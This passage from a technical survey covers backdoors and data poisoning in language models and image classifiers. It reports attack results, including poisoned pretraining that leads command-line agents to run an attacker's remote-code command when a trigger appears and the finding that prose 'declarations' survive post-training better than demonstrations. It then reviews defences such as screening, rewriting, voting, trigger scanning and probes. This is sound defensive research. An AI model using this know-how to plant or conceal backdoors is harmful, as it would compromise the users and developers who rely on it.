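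Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage. Their doubt is reasonable for an attacker who can only publish web pages, but less so for one who uploads a poisoned model for others to build on, because that attacker controls all the training up to the upload.

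Zhan and colleagues tested this supply-chain case with programming agents. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three models, then trained them on clean programming tasks as an unsuspecting customer might:

| Parameters | Attack success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

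Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so one point represents a single input. Reinforcement learning may weaken a backdoor less because the model learns from its own attempts. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, the model doesn't produce the payload and never receives a bad score for it. The reinforcement learning also ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning.

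These results show no steady trend with model size. The largest model is also weak evidence about any such trend, because installing the backdoor had already reduced the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

Zhan and colleagues made variants of the 7-billion-parameter model to test the two factors in their analysis. Among variants whose payload gradients agreed about equally with the clean ones, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants with backdoors of similar strength, the backdoors generally lasted longer when the gradients agreed more. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also attribute the loss of ordinary backdoors to conflict between the two gradients. An attacker can exploit this by preparing a model to withstand fine-tuning. When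 Zhan and colleagues did so with the 7-billion-parameter model, 74% of attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning, up from 20%.

### Poisoned pretraining and a clean agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could affect an agent's actions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents in three stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a fixed command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

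One trigger was a rare string planted in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which occurs naturally on that company's machines. In tests, paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had.

The table gives success rates after all three stages at 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs, for poison that states the rule in prose:

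| Parameters | Trigger | One attempt | At least one of 32 attempts | Range over the three runs, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | File path | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
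| 4 billion | Rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That emphasis is fair when the trigger is a file path that the agent handles all day. If the agent reads a planted web page only once, the attacker's chance of success is 1.8%, the figure for one attempt.

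Repeated attempts also help an attacker less than these averages suggest. If every request had a 1.8% chance per attempt, 44% of requests would produce the payload at least once in 32 attempts ($1-0.982^{32}$). The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. Within that minority, about one attempt in six succeeded. Repeating any other request would probably help the attacker little.

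The triggers alone may not explain the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The file-path tests used requests to set up software, where downloading something is a natural step. Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tests. Their tests without triggers used general command-line tasks and the rare-string tasks, so they don't show how the agent would respond to a set-up request that mentions another company's path. Testing such requests would show how narrow the backdoor is.

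Ordinary tests did not reveal the poison. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the last stage, the poisoned agents chose the right program for 67.2% of command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent, and never produced the payload on these tasks. On the rare-string tasks without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The clean models never produced it, with or without a trigger.

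The success rate rose during post-training. At 4 billion parameters, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 30.2% of requests after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which allowed the backdoor to appear. The 30.2% therefore cannot be used as a baseline for measuring how much of the original backdoor post-training erased.

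### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a made-up conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. A declaration states the same rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a changelog or a forum answer, as if describing how a system normally works. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of requests with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. The rare string succeeded on 10.5% with declarations and 0.0% with demonstrations.

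Their tentative explanation is that demonstrations teach a response, which later conversations can replace, while declarations teach something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Clean post-training trains the agent to use its tools but doesn't correct that belief.

Other experiments support part of this. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that answers in German. The models could then act as those chatbots without having trained on any examples of the behaviour. This worked only when the training data included paraphrases of each description, and it worked better in larger models, which might be one reason declarations grew more effective with size.

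Training on prose documents can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on the documents. However, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) found that training on synthetic documents often but not always implants what they count as a genuine belief. Hu and colleagues' explanation in terms of belief is therefore still a hypothesis.

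Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations as poison, and their gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost perfectly, so demonstrations don't always fail. The advantage of prose may depend on how precise the payload has to be, since gibberish is easy to produce in any chat format, whereas Hu and colleagues' payload is one exact command.

### Share, number and size

Every model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same number of poisoned documents. The results therefore can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. Larger models also trained on fewer tokens per parameter, with about 167 for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

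Some additional runs gave each model a dataset suited to its size. The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string can be set beside the 4-billion-parameter run with the same number:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

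When the number of poisoned documents was held constant, the attack's success rate varied across model sizes without rising steadily. Each of these results comes from a single run, and chance can matter a lot. In the main experiment, the same 4-billion-parameter setup gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. At 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded slightly more often with 2,500 poisoned documents (1.4%) than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, no agent produced the payload after post-training.

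Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested. Their averages at 0.1% poison suggest this, but the individual runs don't, and their largest model has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

### Why some effects fade

The preference shifts that Graf and colleagues planted faded after fine-tuning, more so in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' link between a trigger and a command grew stronger with model size. Scale alone can't explain both results. A possible explanation comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which found that models tend to return towards their pretraining behaviour when later training pushes them away from alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this rebound as stronger in larger models. A rare trigger appears in the pretraining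 data only as part of the poison, whereas Boeing and Airbus also appear in a great deal of ordinary text, so a rebound could weaken the preference the attacker planted. This explanation is speculative because neither paper studied poisoning.

An effect without a trigger can survive later training, even in models larger than Graf and colleagues' largest, so the kind of payload doesn't determine whether an effect lasts either. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, and these persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed a broader tendency by adding documents about AI behaviour to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened such effects but did not remove them.

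Variety in the poisoned data may be part of the explanation. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies. If each text is about 50 tokens, their largest model was trained on each one roughly 26,000 times at the 0.1% rate. Hu and colleagues varied their poisoned texts across 10,000 topics and 50 prose styles. Berglund and colleagues' results with paraphrases suggest that repeating a few texts is a poor way to teach a model something that carries over to new situations.

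Overlap with post-training data is the best-supported explanation, because Zhan and colleagues directly varied the agreement between gradients. It also fits the failure of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests, since safety training teaches the opposite response to the same requests. Survival probably depends on whether clean examples contradict the payload, not just on whether they share its subject. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on many command-line tasks, yet the malicious command survived. However, Zhan and colleagues studied backdoors installed by fine-tuning, and their formula describes only a single small training step.

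An experiment could separate these explanations by planting a command with a trigger, a preference with the same trigger and a preference without one. Each would need the same number of equally varied documents and several runs at each of several model sizes. One copy of every model would then go through post-training with honest product comparisons, and another through post-training without them. If the preference with a trigger lasted as well as the command, the trigger would matter more than the kind of payload. If the preference without a trigger faded only in the copies trained on honest comparisons, overlap would be the main cause. Repeating the runs on a larger dataset, once with the same number of poisoned documents and once with the same share, would show whether the number or the share determines survival.

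## Screening data and training with guarantees

Later training removes some planted behaviours and leaves others, so developers also try to keep poison out of the data or to limit its effect during training. Every such method assumes something about the poison, such as where it enters, what it looks like or how much there is.

### Records of where data came from

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording the source of all data in a cryptographically signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Under the guidance, the people who compile a dataset should publish a hash of each item and sign the original version, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Developers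 should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

Hashes and signatures detect only tampering that happens after they are created. A record of each item's source helps once an attack is discovered, because a developer who finds one poisoned item can remove everything from the same supplier, including items that look harmless individually.

A record of a web page's source does not show who wrote each part of the page. Suppose a newspaper's website carries an article and 40 comments from readers, one of which is poison. The record correctly gives the newspaper's address, the date and the hash, but it attributes the poisoned comment to the newspaper. Graf and colleagues point out that current filters mostly judge whole documents, without separating the publisher's text from readers' comments. To distinguish them, the record would need a source for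 each passage, which requires software that recognises comments when it extracts the text.

The NSA acknowledges that hashes are little help with a fresh web crawl, because there is no approved original to compare a page with. It suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This works only if the attacker can reach just a few sites, but one person can post the same comment on thousands. The method also discards true information that only one site publishes.

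The NSA advises organisations that can't vet a web crawl to avoid using one for now. This is reasonable for the readers named in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. But companies that pretrain large models have no obvious substitute for the web.

Two other suggestions in the guidance work better against general damage than against backdoors. One is to add clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but extra clean data had little effect on the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining. The other is to treat a sudden change in performance as a likely attack and a gradual change as ordinary drift, but a backdoor may not change performance until somebody uses the trigger.

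### Screening by internal activations

A trigger that is hard to see in an image can produce a strong signal inside the network. If a network has learned to classify planes with a certain mark as birds, the mark has to outweigh everything else in the picture. The poisoned "birds" then tend to produce different internal activations from real birds. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this difference to find them:

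1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For all examples with the same label, collect the internal activations $R(x_i)$ from a late layer and subtract their average $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added.
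6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose the activations of 95 clean examples vary by about 1 in every direction, and those of 5 poisoned examples lie 20 away from the clean average in one direction. The activations of all 100 examples then vary most along that direction, and the poison moves their average by 1. If each example's score is its squared distance from the new average along that direction, a typical clean example scores about 2 and a poisoned one about $19^2$, or 361.

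Tran and colleagues prove that this separates nearly all the poison from the clean examples if

$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$

where the two $\mu$ are the groups' average activations, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart, and at 0.1% about $77\sigma$. The researchers didn't try to find the best constant, so the method may work at smaller distances, but the proof does require more separation as the poison becomes rarer.

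They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of a clean network's. In the worst run, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but that run's backdoor had been the weakest before the images were removed, and retraining cut its success rate from 74% to 2%. The method did not work when applied to raw pixels.

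Screening also removes clean data. If the developer allows for 250 poisoned images and doesn't know which class contains them, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for a separate group of examples within each label. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per example, and use a standard algorithm to split the examples into two groups. The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

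The relative sizes of the two groups in a class are a clue to whether it is poisoned. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while most classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the group consists of 6s that the attacker labelled as 7s, the new network will mostly classify them as 6s.

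With 10% of each class poisoned, the grouping was correct for 99.97% of handwritten digits, compared with 58.6% for grouping the raw images. It was correct for every example in the tests on road signs and film reviews. The researchers also repaired a poisoned digit classifier by correcting the labels of the poisoned images and training on those images for another 14 passes, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

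Both methods assume that the poison is a minority of the examples with one label and that the network processes it differently from the rest. The digit and review tests used large amounts of poison, and the road-sign backdoor did not work when 10% or less of the class was poisoned. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), both methods failed on another kind of trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. Spectral signatures also performed poorly against hidden-trigger poison, where the training images never show the trigger. Saha and colleagues applied the method only to the class they had poisoned and let it flag 135 images, but in most tests it found none of the 100 poisoned ones.

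Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around their method without controlling the training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found one. In their attacks, some images with the trigger keep their correct labels. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone, and the activations of poisoned and clean images mix. The table shows how much of the mislabelled poison each screening method removed from CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images:

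| Screening method | Ordinary patch | Ordinary faint overlay | New overlay attack | New patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE, a method from 2021 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

Activation clustering completely missed the ordinary overlay attack. That attack dates from 2017, before activation clustering existed, so an attacker could defeat the defence without knowing about it. Without any defence, the new overlay attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one (76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0%). The new attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

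Poisoned examples with correct labels require a different check. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence against feature collision that compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. An altered photo of a dog would stand out if nearly all its neighbours were fish, even though its label is correct.

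These methods are hard to transfer to pretraining because they compare examples within a label, and web text has no labels. Models of computer code are an intermediate case. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to these models and reports that attacks on them can succeed every time with 1% of the data poisoned. A few hundred poisoned documents would be a far smaller share of a pretraining set.

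### When poison is rare

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter flags all of them along with 1% of the clean ones. That 1% is about a million documents, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. If the filter misses some of the poisoned documents, the proportion is even lower. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need to work full-time for more than eight years.

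A developer could delete everything the filter flags and lose only 1% of the data, but false alarms are rarely spread evenly. A filter for unusual strings, for example, might delete much of the chemistry and computer code. Deleting only the documents that two filters both flag would help if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, with 1% false alarms each, both would flag the same 10,000 or so clean documents, and one in 41 of the documents flagged by both would be poisoned. Real filters probably share many mistakes, because they tend to flag the same odd but harmless documents.

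A filter that removes most of the poison can still leave enough for an attack to work. If the attacker plants $N$ documents and the filter removes a share $r$ of them, $N(1-r)$ remain. Removing 90% of 2,500 documents leaves 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, while 100 was not. To leave at most 100, a filter would have to remove 60% of 250 planted documents, 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000. An attacker can therefore compensate for a good filter by planting more documents, unless the documents share a feature that lets the developer find them all at once.

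### Tracing an output back to its causes

Once someone notices a model misbehaving, the developer can look for the training examples responsible, usually by testing how the output would change without a given example. In the model that guesses the price of bread, removing the one false answer lowers the guess from 4 euros to 3, while removing a correct answer raises it by about a cent.

Retraining a large model once for every example is impossible. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from gradients:

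$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$

Here $z_t$ is the bad output together with its input, $z$ is one of the $n$ training examples, and $H$ describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameters. $\Delta$ estimates how much the loss on the bad output would rise if $z$ had not been in the data. A large positive value suggests that $z$ contributed to the behaviour.

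To trace bad behaviour back to training data, the developer needs an example of that behaviour. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because backdoors cause no errors on typical test inputs. Tracing is therefore more useful after an incident than for screening data beforehand.

It also works best when a few examples each have a large effect. If an attacker planted 300 documents and 250 would have been enough, removing any single document would change almost nothing. The developer then has to test groups of documents, and records of who supplied the data are a practical way to form them. If one of 1,000 suppliers is responsible, the developer can train without half of them, check whether the behaviour remains, and keep halving the suspects until one is left, which takes about ten training runs. That is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely for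 pretraining.

Even this search can identify the wrong supplier. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a model began answering Michael in German only after clean lists of numbers were added to the poisoned ones. If the clean lists came from a different supplier, leaving them out would stop the behaviour and make that supplier appear to be the source of the poison.

### Rewriting the training text

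Developers can have another model reword every training example, in the hope of removing triggers and harmful instructions without having to identify them. For each example, Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, find the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless examples. They give these to the rewriting model as a guide, with an instruction to remove any malicious content, and then fine-tune on the rewritten examples.

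They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting reduced average attack success from 74.6% to 30.7% when the rewriting model had harmless examples to follow, and to 40.2% when it had none. A defence that filters suspicious tokens as the model answers reduced it to 49.0%. In a timing test on one of the attacks, rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while the token filter took 33.7 minutes. In a separate test on clean fine-tuning data, rewriting with harmless examples did not lower any model's average benchmark score.

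A remaining success rate of 30.7% is high, but the test was unusually severe, with 400 of the 800 fine-tuning examples poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt also tested a smaller share, poisoning 2% of 5,000 examples and using no trigger. The largest model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning and 72.0% after it, or 33.4% when rewriting was used. Some of the increase that remained after rewriting could come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the poisoned examples.

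In the rewriting test that Graf and colleagues ran on poisoned web pages, the model had no instruction to remove anything harmful, only to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Documents in which it remained |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An exact repetition of the user's question | 1.0% |
| The trigger for answering harmful requests | 6.7% |
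| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

An attacker would have to plant about 21,000 documents of random characters for 250 to survive this rewriting, but only about 380 documents containing the false claims. A good paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so a model can remove a false claim only if it recognises the claim as false or has instructions to leave such claims out. If no single item in the poison is false, the model has even less to correct.

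Rewriting may be fast enough for larger datasets. Halloran and Bhatt's 800 short examples took 1.13 minutes on one graphics processor, so 100 million of the same length would take about three months, or a day on a hundred processors. Web documents are often much longer and would take more time. The developer must also trust the rewriting model, because a backdoor in it could affect the entire dataset.

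### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A vote among separately trained models can guarantee that a limited amount of poison will not change an answer, whatever form the poison takes. Li and colleagues list this method, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2021), among defences used during training. The developer splits the dataset into parts, for example 250, and trains one classifier on each. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding one example does not move any of the others. All 250 models then classify each input, and the most common answer is the output.

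An attacker who adds one example affects one part of the data, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If $n_1$ models chose the winner and $n_2$ the runner-up, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$

If the winning answer has 160 votes and the runner-up has 60, the guarantee covers up to 50 changes to the training data. Fifty switched votes would produce a tie at 110 each, so this figure holds only if ties go to the original winner; otherwise the guarantee covers 49. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because its new hash may put it in a different part of the data. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

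The guarantee assumes only a limit on the number of changed examples, whatever their triggers, labels or activations. It applies to each input separately, and an input on which the models are almost evenly split gets almost no protection. It ensures that the attacker's examples did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 250 models would give each model 200 images, or about 20 per class. The loss of accuracy would be far worse for a large language model. Protection against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. If they shared the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model, each would get about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough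 for a model with only 26 million parameters, instead of 13 billion. Every answer would also require running all 500 models.

Voting also works poorly for generating text. There are often many good choices for the next token, so models trained on clean data may split their votes and leave the winner with a small lead. A 200-token answer requires 200 votes, and changing the outcome of any one can alter everything that follows.

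The NSA also recommends combining several distinct models, reasoning that poison may affect only some of them. If the models share training data, there is no guarantee that any of them will be unaffected, because they could all learn the same backdoor from one poisoned web crawl.

Recent proofs for language models guarantee less than the vote does. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a limit on the damage from reversed preferences, but only for simple models. Halloran and Bhatt prove that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but they assume that these examples make the rewriting model treat the text as harmless. Their proof doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and it doesn't limit how many poisoned examples can get through or what those examples can do.

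Partitioning is more realistic for a classifier, such as a spam filter, built on a pretrained model. A developer could split 10,000 labelled emails into 50 parts and fine-tune a copy of the model on each, because a pretrained model can learn a simple task from 200 examples. The guarantee would cover only poisoning in the emails, because a backdoor from pretraining would be in all 50 copies, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

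## Finding and removing backdoors in a trained model

A company that downloads a pretrained model often can't screen the training data, because the publisher doesn't supply it. The company has the model's parameters and perhaps a few thousand clean examples of its own. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends a malware scan as a first defence against harmful code in the model file, but the scan won't find a backdoor.

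An inspector has three separate tasks. Detection means deciding whether there is a trigger $T$ for which $f_\theta(T(x))=y_a$ on most inputs $x$, where $y_a$ is the attacker's answer. Trigger recovery means finding $T$ or another trigger that works as well. Removal means changing the parameters so that the trigger no longer produces $y_a$, while keeping accuracy on clean inputs about the same. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An inspector can detect a backdoor and discard the model without learning the trigger, and further training can remove a backdoor that nobody knew about.

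### Rebuilding a trigger in an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean classifier of traffic signs, only a large change would turn pictures of every other sign into "speed limit". If a small sticker is the trigger for that class, a change the size of the sticker is enough. For each class $y_t$, the method searches for the smallest change that sends all pictures there:

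$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,|m|$

Here $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the picture there. The first term favours changes that make the model predict class $y_t$, the second keeps the mask small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

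The search produces one candidate trigger per class, and the inspector looks for one that is unusually small. Suppose the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance from that median is 15. The method multiplies 15 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get a unit of about 22 pixels. A class with a 16-pixel trigger is $(100-16)/22$, or 3.8 units, below the median. Wang and colleagues flag any class more than 2 units below.

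The six backdoored classifiers tested, which covered digits, traffic signs and faces, all scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the method flagged the right person but also 23 others. Some false alarms are expected with so many classes, since on a bell curve about 2% of values fall far enough below the middle to be flagged.

The rebuilt triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they didn't always match the attacker's. In four models they were in the right place and looked roughly similar to the originals. In the other two they were elsewhere in the image and far smaller, in one case about 311 pixels instead of 3,481. Those two backdoors came from a different attack, which retrains a network to respond to a few chosen neurons, and many patterns can activate those neurons.

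The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on all inputs, and that backdoors target only a few classes. On traffic signs, it failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger. If a trigger works only on pictures from one class, the inspector has to search every pair of classes. For the 1,283 people, at 14.6 seconds per search, that would take about nine months on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggested a faster procedure but left testing it for later. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searching for a fixed pattern also misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

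A small rebuilt trigger isn't proof of an attack either. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which Neural Cleanse rebuilt a "trigger" for the class "airplane" that looked like an airplane. Adding an airplane to a picture can make a classifier label it "airplane" even if the model has no backdoor.

### Triggers in text

The search in Neural Cleanse works because pixels can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient shows which changes help. A token can only be replaced with another token, and a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. An image classifier also has a fixed list of classes to check, whereas a language model's payload could be any text.

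Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and that the right prompt makes a model write them out. Their scanner needs the model's parameters but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
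2. Collect the strings that recur in the results.
3. Score each string by its effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, choose its next tokens with unusual confidence and depart from its normal answer.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to output a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. For comparison, the researchers also tried an earlier scanner, which takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. It did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

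Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could still be about 20%. If few models on a public site have backdoors, most of the models that the scanner flags could be clean, just as a filter for rare poison can flag mostly clean data. But a recovered trigger makes each flagged model fairly easy to check.

The last step also depends more on the payload than the first three do. For the hostile sentence, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers became, and for insecure code, it ran a program that finds security flaws. Another payload, such as favouring one company, might need its own measure.

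The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words could activate backdoors in language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger by including training examples that pair similar triggers with normal responses.

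They tested mainly fixed strings, and a trigger defined by meaning is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data, but not the full scanner, which uses a different prompt and many more sampling settings. Leaked text also can't reveal a trigger that was never in the training data, as in hidden-trigger poisoning or the model that adopted the Terminator's goals when told the year was 1984.

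Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how an inspector who already knows a backdoor's payload could find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They used tools to search for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the payload, then tried to interpret what that change represents. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

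### Reading internal activations

A probe can detect that a backdoor is activating even if nobody knows the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a very simple probe, tested on the company's *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations on a question asking whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". Subtracting the "no" activations from the "yes" activations gives a direction $d$. For any new prompt with activations $a$, the probe's score is $a\cdot d$, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

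The scores separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The question mentioned neither the trigger nor the payload. Similar probes worked on several models and payloads. Anthropic attributes this to how prominently these models represent whether a prompt will make them misbehave.

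That prominence may come from how the researchers built the models. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a later study, suggests that the test models may have been too simple. According to a LessWrong post on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that paper reports that simple probes do not carry over to deception that nobody intended. This matters less for poisoning, because a poisoner intends the behaviour and trains it in much as Anthropic did. A more serious worry is that an attacker who controls the training and knows about the probe could train the backdoor to avoid the signal, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. Anthropic's models also got their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the high scores don't show how well a probe would detect one planted in pretraining.

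A probe is also of limited use before release because it reacts to prompts that contain the trigger, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompt to try. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added backdoor removal and more kinds of AI. Research teams wrote detectors, and evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models withheld from the teams. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The tests covered image recognition, text, game-playing and control systems, cybersecurity and, after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, large language models. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see how a supplier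 trained them.

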